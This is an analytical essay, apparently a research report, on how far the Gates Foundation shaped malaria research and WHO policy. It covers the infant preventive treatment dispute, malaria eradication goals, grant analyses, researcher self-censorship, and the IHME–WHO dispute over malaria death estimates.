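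The drug was far less effective in Kumasi by the usual measure, but it prevented nearly as many cases because infants there had malaria almost three times as often. The figure for Manhiça was only about 140. The Consortium could therefore fairly argue that a drug with 30 percent efficacy was worth using, particularly at 23 cents a dose.

These results are good evidence against a conclusion effect on the trials' main outcome. They are weaker evidence about side effects, because detecting those depends more on how long and how carefully a team looks. The reports that stopped the policy in 2007 came from Kumasi and Tamale, where the German government had paid for the trials. That alone does not show that only scientists with another funder would have raised concerns.

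But the trials also differed in design. Those at Kumasi and Tamale included a dose at 15 months, while the Consortium's trials at Manhiça, Kisumu and Korogwe did not. According to the 2006 review that Conteh summarises, at least two suspected cases of Stevens-Johnson syndrome followed a dose in the second year of life. A trial that gave its last dose at nine months could not have detected such cases, however independent its staff were.

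The evidence of rebound was also mixed. *Therapeutic and prophylactic effect of intermittent preventive anti-malarial treatment in infants (IPTi)*, a study of the trials in Kumasi and Lambaréné, found that the risk of malaria rose from about two months after the third dose, a result that came mainly from the Kumasi data. In 2007, the expert group found no rebound in the combined trials in the five months after treatment ended, although three individual trials had shown some.

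A second funder was still useful because it paid for trials of a different dosing schedule, which produced evidence that the Consortium's standard schedule would have missed. But the scientists involved were not fully separate from the Consortium. The Consortium included the German-funded trials in its combined analysis, and the University of Tübingen in Germany was a member.

The Korogwe and Same trial, in which SP failed, ran until 2008, and its results came out in 2009. If WHO had adopted IPTi on the Consortium's original timetable, the policy would have been in place for years before anyone saw those results. The rush to a decision created that risk. There is no sign that the foundation or the Consortium tried to bury the trial's findings, since the researchers did publish them.

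### What the participants told interviewers

In the first half of 2009, while WHO was making its final decision, Oliveira Cruz and Walt interviewed 22 people at the global level: nine researchers, seven policymakers, four people who were both, and two funders. They held another 22 interviews, with 29 people, in Ghana and Tanzania. They also read 62 documents and attended meetings, including the Consortium's last annual meeting.

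Most respondents thought the early excitement about IPTi was understandable. Many Consortium members welcomed the foundation's involvement, especially in 2008, when they felt WHO had stalled. But some researchers saw a conflict of interest because their institutions held other Gates grants. Others feared that people would not speak openly about contentious points, or that junior scientists would be too intimidated to question procedures. One respondent wondered whether there had been "a party line" in favour of IPTi that nobody could break.

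This is close to what Kochi described, but the evidence is weak. Only one person made the "party line" remark. The others described what they feared might happen, and the article gives no case of a scientist who withheld a finding or lost a grant.

D'Souza conducted 29 interviews between October 2014 and October 2015, and reports in the thesis that a few Consortium members had met hostility from senior colleagues when they raised inconclusive results or unexplained side effects. Some also resented having to pass the Consortium's internal review before they could submit papers to journals. Internal review is common in large collaborations and can catch mistakes, but these researchers felt that it also shaped the message.

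The most serious allegation concerns the combined analysis. One member told D'Souza that people on a conference call had changed the outcome being measured to get the best figure, until one version showed more deaths among treated infants. Choosing an outcome after seeing the data is a form of bias, because with enough outcomes to choose from, one will look good by chance. D'Souza notes that other interviewees did not commonly repeat the claim.

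Combining the six site results by a standard method gives an efficacy of 30 percent, the same as the Consortium's main figure. This check can't show whether anyone chose selectively among other outcomes, such as deaths or anaemia. Finding that out would have required an outside audit of the kind the Institute of Medicine recommended.

Both interview studies have ties to the people they describe. The IPTi Consortium paid for Oliveira Cruz and Walt's study and helped them get access to people and documents. D'Souza was managing another Gates-funded malaria consortium, worth $40 million, and also worked part-time for WHO's malaria department. All three did their research at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, which belonged to the IPTi Consortium. One would expect these ties to soften criticism of the foundation, so the published criticism deserves more weight, and the absence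 of worse findings is weaker evidence that nothing worse happened.

Some of the strongest criticisms came from the foundation's own people. A staff member told D'Souza that WHO had seen the Consortium more as advocates than as unbiased investigators, and that others thought the foundation was paying for a recommendation regardless of the evidence. Asked whether the effort had been worth it, the staff member said, "No, we got it wrong." Yamada had told McNeil in 2008 that the foundation did not second-guess its scientists, which may be true, but in this dispute the foundation mainly put pressure on WHO.

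The foundation also had good reason to complain. Participants did not know how WHO chose the expert group's members or what standard the evidence had to meet. The staff member thought it absurd that WHO began to insist on published papers after the expert group had reviewed unpublished trials in 2006. WHO had also been much less demanding in 2000, when it recommended a similar treatment for pregnant women on very limited evidence. Kochi ran the department that made the process opaque, and he shares the blame for the distrust that followed.

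The scientists disagreed among themselves as well. Some in the Consortium thought they had a duty to campaign for a treatment that worked, while others thought scientists should publish and leave the rest to governments. A real cartel would have had a common position, and its members probably would not have told interviewers about their disagreements while the decision was pending.

### The seasonal treatment that passed easily

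Seasonal malaria chemoprevention (SMC) is a useful comparison because the Gates Foundation also paid for many of its trials. Health workers give children under five a monthly course of SP and a second drug, amodiaquine, for up to four months during the malaria season. Results from the first trial, in Senegal, appeared in 2006. D'Souza and Parkhurst chose the two treatments because participants in their study remembered WHO's handling of them very differently.

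| | IPTi | SMC |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy in the first trial | 59% | 86% |
| Combined efficacy | 30% | 75% |
| Where researchers tested it | Many parts of Africa | Highly seasonal parts of West Africa |
| Consortium with a policy deadline | Yes | No |
| Expert group meetings | Three | One |
| First publication to WHO policy | Nine years | Six years |
| Countries using it by 2018 | One | Twelve |

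The expert group approved SMC unanimously in May 2011, and WHO issued its recommendation in March 2012. Researchers who had worked on SMC told D'Souza that the foundation had put no pressure on them or on WHO. They had no official deadline, and they consulted WHO informally about what evidence it would need.

Gates money alone therefore did not cause the fight over IPTi. The foundation behaved differently the second time, and several interviewees thought it had learned from the first. It is hard to say how much this mattered because much else had changed. SMC worked much better, its results were consistent, and researchers had tested it in the region where governments would use it. Kochi had left, and WHO had reformed its advisory system with a Gates Foundation grant. A treatment with 75 percent efficacy might have passed easily even if the foundation had been as pushy as before.

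SMC's smooth approval also does not prove that it was scrutinized better, since a funder that had captured a field would see its proposals pass without much argument. One interviewee who advised WHO thought that the SMC studies had probably not met the same formal standards as the IPTi trials, but that the effect was so large that nobody questioned them. The expert group had no long-term data on rebound for SMC either, and accepted it anyway. The large and repeated effect is a good reason to trust the decision, but the bitter dispute over IPTi led people to examine its side effects, statistics and sponsors far more closely than SMC's.

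### After the approval

WHO's recommendation did little at first to spread IPTi. No country had adopted it by the end of 2011, although WHO had only published its practical guidelines that September. By 2018 one country had. Brian Greenwood, who had worked on both treatments, blamed the slow uptake on IPTi's modest effect, WHO's restrictive wording, a shift of malaria towards older children and a lack of local champions. National governments evidently did not feel bound to adopt a policy just because the Gates Foundation had backed it.

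Researchers have found conflicting evidence on whether IPTi saves lives. In southern Tanzania, a team randomly chose 12 of 24 administrative divisions to receive it through ordinary health services from 2005, and found no effect on child survival that it could attribute to the treatment. Oliveira Cruz and Walt point to practical problems such as low coverage and late doses. The disappointing result again came from people with every reason to want a good one. The rollout was a Consortium project, and four scientists from the Ifakara trial co-wrote its earlier report, Armstrong Schellenberg, Shirima and colleagues' *Community effectiveness of intermittent preventive treatment for infants (IPTi)* (2010).

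A trial in Mali had more favorable results. *The implementation of malaria intermittent preventive treatment with sulphadoxine-pyrimethamine in infants* (Dicko, Konare and colleagues, 2012) compared 11 health sub-districts that offered IPTi with 11 that did not. Among nearly 6,000 children aged 4 to 18 months, 86 died in the areas with IPTi and 112 in the others. After adjustment, the death rate was 27 percent lower with IPTi (confidence interval 3 to 45 percent).

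That result is weaker than it looks. Vaccination rates also rose more in the treated areas, which could have prevented some of the deaths. And children in the same sub-district share clinics, rainfall and mosquitoes, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated children would. Dicko and colleagues allowed for this when they planned the size of the study but do not describe doing so in their analysis. Applying the figure they used in planning widens the interval, which then runs from 48 percent fewer deaths to 3 percent more. The trial is encouraging, but together with the Tanzanian result it leaves the effect on survival uncertain.

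The Consortium appears to have been right about safety. Further investigation found that the alarming skin reactions were probably not Stevens-Johnson syndrome. *Intermittent Preventive Treatment for Malaria in Papua New Guinean Infants* (2012) reports no severe skin reactions caused by the drug among more than 15,000 children treated with SP-based regimens in well-controlled trials. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because even with no cases among 15,000 children, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 5,000. WHO could not have known even this much in 2007, so its caution was justified at the time.

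People with no obvious stake in IPTi still debated whether it was worth recommending. A 2009 commentary in The Lancet, quoted by Conteh, raised the possibility that it was "the wrong drug at the wrong dose at the wrong time" and described WHO's judgement that the benefits exceeded the risks as "a close call".

WHO has since moved further towards the Consortium's position. In June 2022 it renamed the treatment perennial malaria chemoprevention and gave countries more freedom over the schedule, including the option to continue doses into the second year of life. The expert group had been worried about suspected skin reactions at that age.

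## Did the foundation's priorities become the field's priorities?

The foundation's goal of eradicating malaria largely became the field's goal. It had been out of favor for decades when Bill and Melinda Gates revived it in 2007. By 2020, *Researchers' perceptions of malaria eradication* (Brew, Pradhan and colleagues, 2020) reported that experts seemed to agree that eradication was desirable and to differ only over whether and when it would happen. But most of the researchers who answered the paper's survey thought it was at least 50 years away. The foundation seems to have changed the field's goal much more than its researchers' beliefs.

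### The return of eradication

Malaria control means reducing the disease until it is no longer a major health problem. Elimination means stopping local transmission in one country, and eradication means permanently ending infections worldwide.

WHO launched a global eradication campaign in 1955, relying mainly on the insecticide DDT. In Sri Lanka, cases fell from a million that year to 18 in 1963, then climbed to 537,000 by 1969 after a cutback in spraying, according to McNeil's *Eradicate Malaria?*, which the research network WWARN reposted. WHO suspended the campaign in 1969 because it could not eliminate malaria in Africa with the tools it had. *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* describes the next three decades as a period of control, which people then saw as opposed to eradication. Even proposals meant to be provocative were modest. The biggest ambition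 among those put to an expert panel in the late 1990s was to control malaria across Africa by 2030, according to the retrospective *Roll Back Malaria*.

On 17 October 2007, at a conference they had convened in Seattle, the Gateses called on the world to adopt malaria eradication as its goal. Richard Feachem, a former head of the Global Fund, called this "a shock to the system" in Pambazuka News' *The great malaria debate* (2010), because malaria specialists had avoided the word "eradication" for a couple of decades.

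Others besides the Gateses were setting more ambitious goals. The African Union called for the elimination of malaria from the continent in the same year. *A new global malaria eradication strategy* (2008), an article in The Lancet, described growing impatience with low ambitions, encouraged by falling case numbers in some countries and progress on a vaccine. The field might have moved towards eradication without the foundation, though probably more slowly.

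Several specialists objected in early 2008. Kochi, who thought the goal too expensive, complained that officials from Rwanda and Zanzibar were already asking him about money for elimination. Awash Teklehaimanot of Columbia University suggested waiting 10 or 15 years to consider the idea. Clive Shiff of Johns Hopkins, who had fought malaria in Rhodesia in the 1950s, called eradication "a pipe dream" unless Africa could end its poverty and civil strife. Lines, of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, argued in *Tackling malaria today* (2008) that elimination was "still not feasible" in most countries with malaria.

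Columbia, Johns Hopkins and the London School were among the foundation's 20 largest grantees in global health, each with $90 million or more by the end of 2007. The doubters who worked there spoke on the record even though their employers had a lot of funding to lose. They may not have received any of that money themselves.

McNeil heard the debate mostly in conference hallways, because some scientists feared that enthusiasm for eradication was now compulsory. A week after the Seattle call, the head of a Gates-funded organisation joked to a small audience that eradication was "the new marching order" and that they should go along with it if they wanted funding. He added that the goal needed a date like 2050, far enough off that nobody could hold them accountable. He later asked McNeil not to quote him, dropped the joke and repeatedly said that eradication was his organisation's goal. Rabinovich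 denied that the foundation's decisions depended on whether people agreed with the Gateses' public statements. One joke is weak evidence, but if he meant it, he adopted the goal without being ordered to, because he expected the funder to reward it.

### What the goal changed in research

In 2008 scientists began a two-year consultation called malERA (Malaria Eradication Research Agenda) to work out what research eradication would require. They published the result in 2011. Alonso's *A Research Agenda to Underpin Malaria Eradication* introduced it and described a "paradigm shift" from controlling malaria to interrupting its transmission. Shortly before publication, a newspaper report described the scientists drawing up the plan as foundation-funded, according to KFF's summary, *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation’s Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting*. The foundation thus announced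 the goal and then supported the people who decided which research would serve it. Scientists updated the agenda in 2016, and *malERA*, which introduced the update, treats global eradication as the long-term aim.

The new goal made different products look worth developing. Unlike an ordinary vaccine, a transmission-blocking vaccine would not protect the person who receives it from illness, but it would prevent mosquitoes that bit them from infecting anyone else. Such a vaccine is useful mainly for stopping transmission altogether, and on its own would be of little use to a health ministry that only wanted fewer sick children. The foundation's emphasis on it after 2007 is therefore good evidence that the goal influenced research.

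KFF also reports interest in a pill that would both cure malaria and block its spread, and growing attention to a type of malaria, widespread in Asia and South America, that can lie dormant and cause relapses. The Gates Foundation's *Strategy Overview* (2011) explains these choices. The foundation assumed that existing tools could not achieve eradication, especially as parasites and mosquitoes became resistant to them, so it paid for new ones that could interrupt transmission. Neither source gives a dollar figure for the shift.

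This kind of steering can be useful. A transmission-blocking vaccine does not directly protect the person who takes it, so companies have little reason to develop one, and a charity may be the only likely backer.

The foundation was less prominent in decisions about malaria control within countries. *Competing interests, clashing ideas and institutionalizing influence* (Parkhurst, Ghilardi et al., 2020) draws on 2018 interviews with 177 people in seven African countries and at global agencies. National officials had to balance global goals against local conditions, but when asked about funding, interviewees mostly discussed the US President's Malaria Initiative and the Global Fund rather than the Gates Foundation. The foundation may still have had some indirect influence through the Global Fund, to which it had awarded $651 million by the end of 2007.

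### Two reports on whether to set a date

In 2019 two groups of experts published conclusions on when eradication might happen. Chan had commissioned one of them, WHO's Strategic Advisory Group on Malaria Eradication, in 2016. It supported the goal of a malaria-free world but declined to set a deadline, writing that eradication by a specific date "is not a promise we can make". The group pointed to stalling progress and thought the world was unlikely to meet WHO's interim targets.

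The Lancet Commission on malaria eradication, which Feachem led, concluded that eradication by 2050 was necessary and attainable. Feachem (2014) had already argued for a deadline in *Malaria 2050*. He reasoned that planners could work backwards from 2050 to determine what the malaria map would have to look like in 2040 and 2030, and set targets every five years, with matching timelines for new drugs and vaccines.

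The argument against setting a deadline is that missing it can do harm. In 1957, President Eisenhower told Congress that the world could expect to be rid of malaria in five years. Brew and colleagues note that after the eradication campaign failed, interest and funding fell and the disease came back.

Both groups had ties to the foundation, so those ties do not explain why they disagreed. The foundation had helped fund the creation of Feachem's institute at the University of California, San Francisco. WHO was also a major grantee, and Chan had endorsed the Gateses' goal as soon as they announced it, but the group she set up still refused to name a date.

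The choice of leader may have mattered more. In 2008 Feachem told McNeil that he hoped for elimination by 2050, the date the commission settled on 11 years later. The report's title also included "within a generation", a phrase the foundation used for the same goal. The commission's analysis may still be right, but a group led by a long-standing advocate was more likely to produce an optimistic report, whoever paid for it.

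Both groups endorsed eradication as a goal. In 2008 specialists were still arguing about whether to pursue it at all, but by 2019 they mainly disagreed about the deadline. This shift is the strongest sign in the episode that the foundation influenced the field's agenda.

Researchers in general were less hopeful than the commission. Around the end of 2016, Brew and colleagues emailed a survey to researchers who had been first author on a malaria paper since 2010. They sent 7,918 invitations, and 884 people (11 percent) took part. Of those who estimated how many years eradication would take, three-quarters said 50 or more. The survey also asked for the probability of eradication. After adjustment for who had responded, the average answer rose by about one percentage point per year, from 10 percent within 10 years to 30 percent within 30, which implies about a one-in-three chance of eradication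 by 2050.

The survey probably understated pessimism among leading scientists, because heavily cited researchers were more pessimistic than others and less likely to respond. If the foundation's money had pushed scientists towards its own view of what was feasible, they would probably have been more optimistic nine years after the Seattle call. But without a similar survey from before 2007, it is impossible to rule out that they were even more pessimistic then.

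Events since 2019 have favoured the cautious view. WHO's *World malaria report 2025* (2025) estimates 282 million cases in 2024, nine million more than the year before, and 610,000 deaths. WHO officials were still citing the report in October 2026, according to allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026). Cases would have to fall by about 38 percent every year to drop below a thousand by 2050. In *Statement by Peter Sands on the World Malaria Report 2025* (2025), Sands, the current head of the Global Fund, expected the figures for 2025 to be even worse.

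The foundation's 2011 strategy backed a target of near-zero deaths by 2015 and put the toll for 2008 at 243 million cases and 863,000 deaths. In 2024, deaths were about 29 percent lower than that and cases were higher, though Africa's population has grown a great deal and estimates from different reports are not strictly comparable. Elimination has gone better in countries with less malaria. According to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026), 47 countries are certified malaria-free and 37 reported fewer than 1,000 cases in 2024.

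WHO blames the poor results on drug and insecticide resistance, climate change, shrinking aid and inadequate coverage. All of these would also have hurt a campaign that aimed only at control, so the results do not show that Kochi was right about eradication doing harm.

### What counts of the foundation's grants can show

The best-known study of the foundation's priorities, *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation’s grant-making programme for global health* (McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2009), covered all 1,094 global health grants listed on the foundation's websites from 1998 to 2007, worth $8.95 billion. McCoy and colleagues sorted the grants by recipient, activity and disease, and divided the money evenly when a grant fitted several categories. Malaria received 13.7 percent of the money, or about $1.2 billion, the same figure McNeil reported in 2008. HIV received 17.9 percent and maternal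 health 2 percent. At least half of the money was linked to vaccination, which McCoy and colleagues connected to Bill Gates's optimism about technology.

McCoy and colleagues offer some support for the view that the foundation neglects the biggest causes of illness, but they compare its funding with disease burden in only a few sentences and call this "a cursory look". They suggest that HIV and malaria received priority over maternal health and mental illness, and point out that premature birth, low birthweight and injuries at birth made up 8 percent of the disease burden in low-income countries. But the foundation may have paid for work on those conditions under another heading, such as child health, which received 11.3 percent of the money. One of the 20 largest grants gave Save the Children $60 million for newborn care.

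The study also counted money awarded rather than money spent, and it left out organisations that received grants indirectly. Malaria grantees objected in *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation* that this undermined the study's conclusions.

Even a perfect count of the foundation's spending would not show whether the field followed its priorities. A charity could dominate what scientists study even if its spending matched disease burden exactly, and a charity with unusual priorities might influence no one. Measuring the foundation's influence would require knowing how other funders and researchers changed their priorities after the foundation set its own, which McCoy and colleagues did not examine.

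In 2025 researchers at Queen Mary University of London did a similar count of the foundation's grants to WHO, again using the foundation's website, and found 640 grants worth $5.5 billion between 2000 and 2024. The figures come from CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues* and BMJ Group's *Over half of Gates Foundation grants to WHO have targeted polio*.

| Purpose of grants to WHO, 2000–2024 | Amount | Share of total |
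|---|---|---|
| Polio | $3.2bn | almost 60% |
| Vaccine programmes and related projects | $2.9bn | 53% |
| Mosquito-borne disease, mostly malaria | $297m | 5% |
| Strengthening health systems | $37m | 0.7% |
| Water and sanitation | $12m | 0.2% |

The polio and vaccine rows overlap, so one cannot add them together. The foundation supplied 56.5 percent of WHO's polio funding in 2022 and 2023, but only 9.5 percent of the agency's total revenue from 2010 to 2023. Voluntary contributions make up about nine-tenths of WHO's income, and donors earmark almost all of them for particular projects. The researchers concluded that work donors like gets more money than it needs while other work gets too little. They blamed much of this on WHO's member states, which had failed for four decades to raise their regular dues enough.

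These totals can't show what WHO would have done without the money. The global campaign against polio began in 1988, twelve years before the foundation existed, so it is a doubtful example of a donor imposing its priorities. The foundation may have kept the campaign larger, or going longer, than governments would have. A spokesperson told CIDRAP that governments were mainly responsible for funding WHO and that the foundation hoped its own share would shrink.

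### Does the foundation fill gaps?

The foundation's main defence is that it works on problems that "get too little attention and funding", as it put it in 2011. McCoy and colleagues accepted that this might explain some of its choices. If it does, the foundation should spend most where other funders spend least. Mosquito-control research, where the foundation was the main source of growth in 2009, fits this well. HIV fits badly. It received the largest share of the foundation's health grants, although the NIH alone was paying for more than half of the HIV research in the G-FINDER survey. (Some of the foundation's HIV money went to treatment and prevention, where the gaps may have been different.)

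A rich foundation that fills a funding gap can also keep other funders out, because they have less reason to enter a speciality it already funds. The scientists in that speciality then have no other source of funding.

The foundation can also say that it has been open about its priorities. Its public 2011 strategy set eradication as the goal and identified the products the foundation thought eradication required. This let critics argue with its choices. But it also showed applicants what to propose, so publishing a priority may increase its effect on the field.

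The strategy also describes advocacy "through the use of our voice and that of our grantees". This advocacy was meant to keep governments and donors paying for malaria work, which most malaria scientists would support anyway, and did not involve endorsing particular findings. But outsiders who hear a grantee praise the campaign against malaria cannot easily tell how much of the enthusiasm is independent of the foundation.

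### A vaccine that fell short of the foundation's goal

WHO and the foundation had different standards for RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine that WHO recommended. The foundation had paid for much of the vaccine's development. In 2004 it gave PATH, a Seattle non-profit, $100 million for its wider malaria vaccine programme, and in 2005 it gave PATH another $108 million for clinical work on RTS,S.

By 2011 the Gates Foundation already wanted a better vaccine than RTS,S, though it was still paying for work towards a licence. Mid-stage trials had shown up to 53 percent protection against illness, and the foundation called RTS,S the most significant achievement in malaria vaccines to date. But it wrote that eradication would need more effective vaccines that blocked transmission, and that a highly effective one would probably take several decades.

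WHO recommended the RTS,S malaria vaccine for children in 2021 (allAfrica, *Five Years On From First Vaccine, Fight Against Malaria Sees Progress*, 2026). A vaccine can be worth giving because it keeps some children from falling ill, even if it brings eradication no closer. WHO would have had much less reason to recommend RTS,S if it had cared only about the foundation's long-term goal of eradication.

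The foundation still had a large influence on the outcome, because without its grants WHO might have had no malaria vaccine to consider in 2021. Its earlier choice of what to develop continued to affect policy after it had shifted its hopes to other products. By April 2026, 25 countries were rolling out malaria vaccines to protect 10 million children a year.

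## Did researchers hold back from disagreeing with the foundation?

Some people in global health kept their criticisms of the Gates Foundation to themselves, and a few have admitted this to interviewers. It is much harder to tell how many kept quiet, or whether malaria scientists were among them. Most of the published testimony comes from officials, health workers and vaccine experts. Interviewers who promised anonymity also met many people who sincerely agreed with the foundation.

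### Why silence is hard to study

Self-censorship means withholding criticism for fear of losing money or standing, without being told to. A scientist who agrees with a funder and one who is afraid to disagree both publish no criticism, so their public records look the same. Because the funder need not threaten anyone, there may also be no letter or email to serve as evidence.

Named critics were evidently able to speak out, but the people with the most to lose are the least likely to be among them. Anonymous sources can partly fill this gap, though nobody can check their stories, hear the other side, or tell whether two books quote the same person.

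The charge can also easily become impossible to refute. If praise for the foundation counts as a sign of fear and criticism as the courage of a few, any statement will support it. Undark comes close to this when it reports that many experts have overwhelmingly positive views of the foundation, "at least in public", and that this may partly reflect a "Bill Chill", a reluctance among recipients to criticise their funder. The political scientist Jeremy Youde, who made this point, may well be right, but he was describing how other people behave, not saying that he had held back himself.

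### What people said in private

The most useful testimony comes from *The GAVI Alliance and the ‘Gates approach’ to health system strengthening* (2014), by the anthropologist Katerini Storeng. It studies Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries. Gavi started with Gates money, and the foundation has a say on its board. Between 2010 and 2013, Storeng interviewed 22 current and former senior people at Gavi, UN agencies, aid donors, charities and leading public health schools. She chose members of what she calls the global health elite, so she did not interview junior staff.

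The people she interviewed disagreed about whether Gavi should also pay for health systems, meaning the clinics, staff and transport that get vaccines to children. One recalled Bill Gates calling such spending "a complete waste of money". Many criticised Gates's approach in private but admitted they found it very difficult to do so in public. A former Gavi employee said that colleagues used to take down their health systems posters when Gates visited. An academic who had criticised the foundation's ideas said it had been hard to find a journal willing to publish the critique.

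This is better evidence than a general complaint about fear, because Storeng heard people express views they said they kept out of public debate. But she does not say how many of the 22 felt this way. The dispute was also about how to spend aid, not about whether a research finding was true. Taking down a poster before a donor visits could be ordinary tact. Storeng gives several reasons besides money for the deference, including Gates's personal standing and the low scientific prestige of health systems work.

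Her interviews also contain some of the best evidence of honest agreement. Most of the vaccine experts she met shared Gates's doubts about health systems, and she had promised them anonymity, so they had little to gain from flattering him. In 2005 Gavi's board narrowly voted to support health systems despite the foundation's strong opposition, and up to a quarter of Gavi's funding later went to that goal. By December 2012, however, most of the original advocates had left Gavi. There was a rumour that its chief executive, Julian Lob-Levitt, had lost his job for taking their side. Even if the rumour was false, it could have discouraged colleagues who believed it from speaking up.

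Global Health Watch makes a stronger charge, describing "a profound degree of self-censorship" and saying that people seem scared to contradict the foundation even on technical questions. It interviewed 21 experts from universities, charities, WHO and governments. Several described specific incidents but asked the network not to publish them, for fear of being identified. One would expect such requests if people were frightened, but they mean that readers cannot examine the incidents behind the conclusion.

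Linsey McGoey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, wrote *No Such Thing as a Free Gift* (2015), a book critical of the foundation. In Current Affairs' *How Bill Gates Makes the World Worse Off* (2022), McGoey recalls that some people were horrified to hear about the project. Yet the vast majority of the activists and health workers she met in Ghana criticised the foundation to her, mainly because they thought it drew resources away from public health services. McGoey had moved for years in left-wing circles where such criticism was common, so the people she met may have leaned the same way. Some had good things to say, and in acTVism's *Bill Gates Foundation and the Price of Philanthropy* (2020) she mentions WHO staff who praised the foundation for funding reproductive health when the US government would not.

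McGoey also found that some critics held back out of respect for Gates's other work rather than fear. American education activists opposed his support for charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. They told her that they did not want to undermine his great work overseas, which they knew much less about. Malaria scientists could likewise have given a generous donor the benefit of the doubt outside their own speciality.

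Almost nobody would give the journalist Tim Schwab an interview for *The Bill Gates Problem* (2023), according to *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Bertram's (2023) review of the book. Most of Schwab's anonymous sources said that criticising a funder they relied on or might need later would be "career suicide". Bertram, who has worked for several Gates-funded organisations, found this believable and called for an end to "absurd self-censoring". But people had another reason to avoid Schwab. Bertram thought parts of the book came across as character assassination, and a scientist who admired the foundation would hardly have wanted to help with that.

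The clearest first-hand account is from a UNICEF official who spoke anonymously to Manjari Mahajan, a professor at the New School in New York. Schwab quotes it in a 2020 article for The Nation. UNICEF was receiving millions of dollars from the foundation for a polio campaign in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The official would not publicly criticise a research institute that the foundation also funded, because this "could potentially alienate the Gates Foundation". The official mentions no threat. This is only one person's account, and it comes from an official rather than a scientist.

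Academic articles repeat the charge of self-censorship so often that it looks better supported than it is. Reubi (2018), in *Epidemiological accountability*, collects several versions, including David McCoy's claim that scientists stay silent for fear of losing funding and Youde's phrase "cartel mentality". McCoy published his claim in a chapter written with McGoey, and Youde's phrase closely resembles the language of Kochi's memo. The critics read and cite one another, so five articles that mention self-censorship may not draw on five separate sets of witnesses.

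None of these people was clearly a malaria scientist who admitted withholding a scientific criticism. The closest testimony comes from the infant-treatment dispute, where some researchers said colleagues did not welcome doubts.

### The people who did speak

Many people criticised the foundation under their own names. The Lancet published McCoy's study of its grants in 2009, and the journal's editors asked whether following the Gates family's interests was a "whimsical governance principle". Criticising the foundation does not seem to have ruined McCoy's career. By 2025 he was at a United Nations University institute that had received Gates money, and he was still criticising the foundation in Undark. According to Undark, every university in its article had received at least one Gates grant, and several of the critics it quoted worked at those universities.

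A grant to the university matters less to a critic than who pays the critic's own salary. Storeng had a post at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, one of the foundation's large grantees, but the Norwegian Research Council paid for her Gavi study. Marlee Tichenor, another critic, had a Wellcome Trust fellowship when she wrote about the foundation in 2018. Schwab notes that the foundation has limited influence in the social sciences, where many of its critics work.

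One would expect this pattern if dependence on the foundation kept people quiet. It would also appear if nobody was afraid, since sociologists and anthropologists study power and tend to be suspicious of billionaires, while malaria biologists may be more interested in parasites than in the foundation's governance.

Researchers who spoke up were also not always heard. Kok, Rodrigues and colleagues (2012), in *The emergence and current performance of a health research system*, interviewed 39 people chosen for their roles in funding, doing or using health research in Guinea-Bissau. A Danish-Guinean project there had found that girls who received a high-dose measles vaccine died at twice the rate of girls who received the standard one. WHO first dismissed the finding and kept recommending the high-dose vaccine, then withdrew the recommendation after researchers saw the same pattern in Haiti in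 1992.

The project's later findings on other vaccines met similar resistance. One researcher complained to Kok and colleagues that "there is only one structure", which pays for both the policy and the research. Their study does not name the Gates Foundation, and the measles dispute predates the foundation. The dispute shows that global health agencies could ignore unwelcome results without the foundation's influence, and that researchers with other funding sometimes published such results anyway.

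### The dispute over malaria deaths

In February 2012, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a Gates-funded institute at the University of Washington in Seattle, contradicted WHO on the number of malaria deaths. IHME estimated in The Lancet that malaria had killed about 1.24 million people in 2010, while WHO's figure was 655,000. WHO's uncertainty range ended at 907,000 and IHME's began at 929,000, so the two did not overlap.

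Such a wide gap was possible because nobody counts most malaria deaths. Many people in poor countries die at home, without a doctor to record the cause. Researchers often rely on verbal autopsies, in which an interviewer asks relatives about the dead person's symptoms, and then use statistical models to estimate deaths for places and years without data.

| Deaths in 2010 | IHME | WHO |
|---|---|---|
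| Children under five | 714,000 | about 563,000 |
| Everyone older | 524,000 | about 92,000 |
| Total | 1,238,000 | 655,000 |

About three-quarters of the gap came from people aged five or over. Malaria specialists had long believed that people who grow up with constant infection acquire enough immunity to survive it, and WHO estimated few adult deaths in Africa. IHME gave more weight to verbal autopsies and other records that listed malaria as the cause of many adult deaths. Critics replied that relatives cannot reliably tell malaria from other fevers, so IHME's method could count deaths from other infections as malaria deaths.

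The two organizations' estimates have since moved closer together. For 2013, IHME estimated about 855,000 deaths and WHO 584,000. IHME also cut its estimate for the peak year, 2004, from 1.8 million to 1.2 million. For 2019, IHME estimated about 643,000 deaths and WHO 409,000, which WHO raised to 558,000 after changing how it assigned causes to child deaths. IHME's estimate was 89 percent higher than WHO's for 2010, but only 15 percent higher than WHO's revised figure for 2019. Both organizations had changed their methods, so neither had been entirely right in 2012.

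The dispute counts against the idea that Gates money made everyone in malaria research say the same thing. IHME's scientists challenged WHO's official number, and the argument probably improved the estimates. But they were not disagreeing with the foundation. A higher death toll made malaria look like a better cause for donors, and the 2012 article concluded that eradicating the disease would require them to give more. IHME could have reached this conclusion honestly, but it did not have to risk displeasing the foundation to say so.

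### One funder behind two authorities

The foundation created IHME in 2007 with a $105 million grant, although WHO already had a programme for health statistics. The grant prompted the complaint that the foundation was building its own WHO. According to The Nation, Gates said he wanted "everybody" to view IHME's work as "the definitive source of information", which suggests he wanted more than a competitor to WHO.

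In 2005 the foundation also gave $50 million to start the Health Metrics Network in Geneva, which helped governments improve their own health data until it closed in 2013, according to *Guilty until proven innocent*, an article on maternal death statistics. The foundation told Global Health Watch that funding the network and IHME would make it easier to measure the effect of health spending, including its own. It is responsible for a donor to check whether its grants work, but the foundation was also paying the people who measured the results.

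The Nation gives an example from malaria. Where IHME lacks death records, it estimates deaths partly from the number of bed nets in an area, assuming that more nets mean less malaria. A 2015 study used IHME's estimates to argue that an aid programme that distributed nets was saving lives. The foundation had funded both IHME and the aid programme. The demographer Stéphane Helleringer called the study's reasoning circular, because the benefit of nets was already built into the data. Eran Bendavid of Stanford, who co-wrote the study, agreed that this was "a real issue for my paper" and warned people to be very cautious with IHME's data. His openness is a small piece of evidence against a general fear of speaking.

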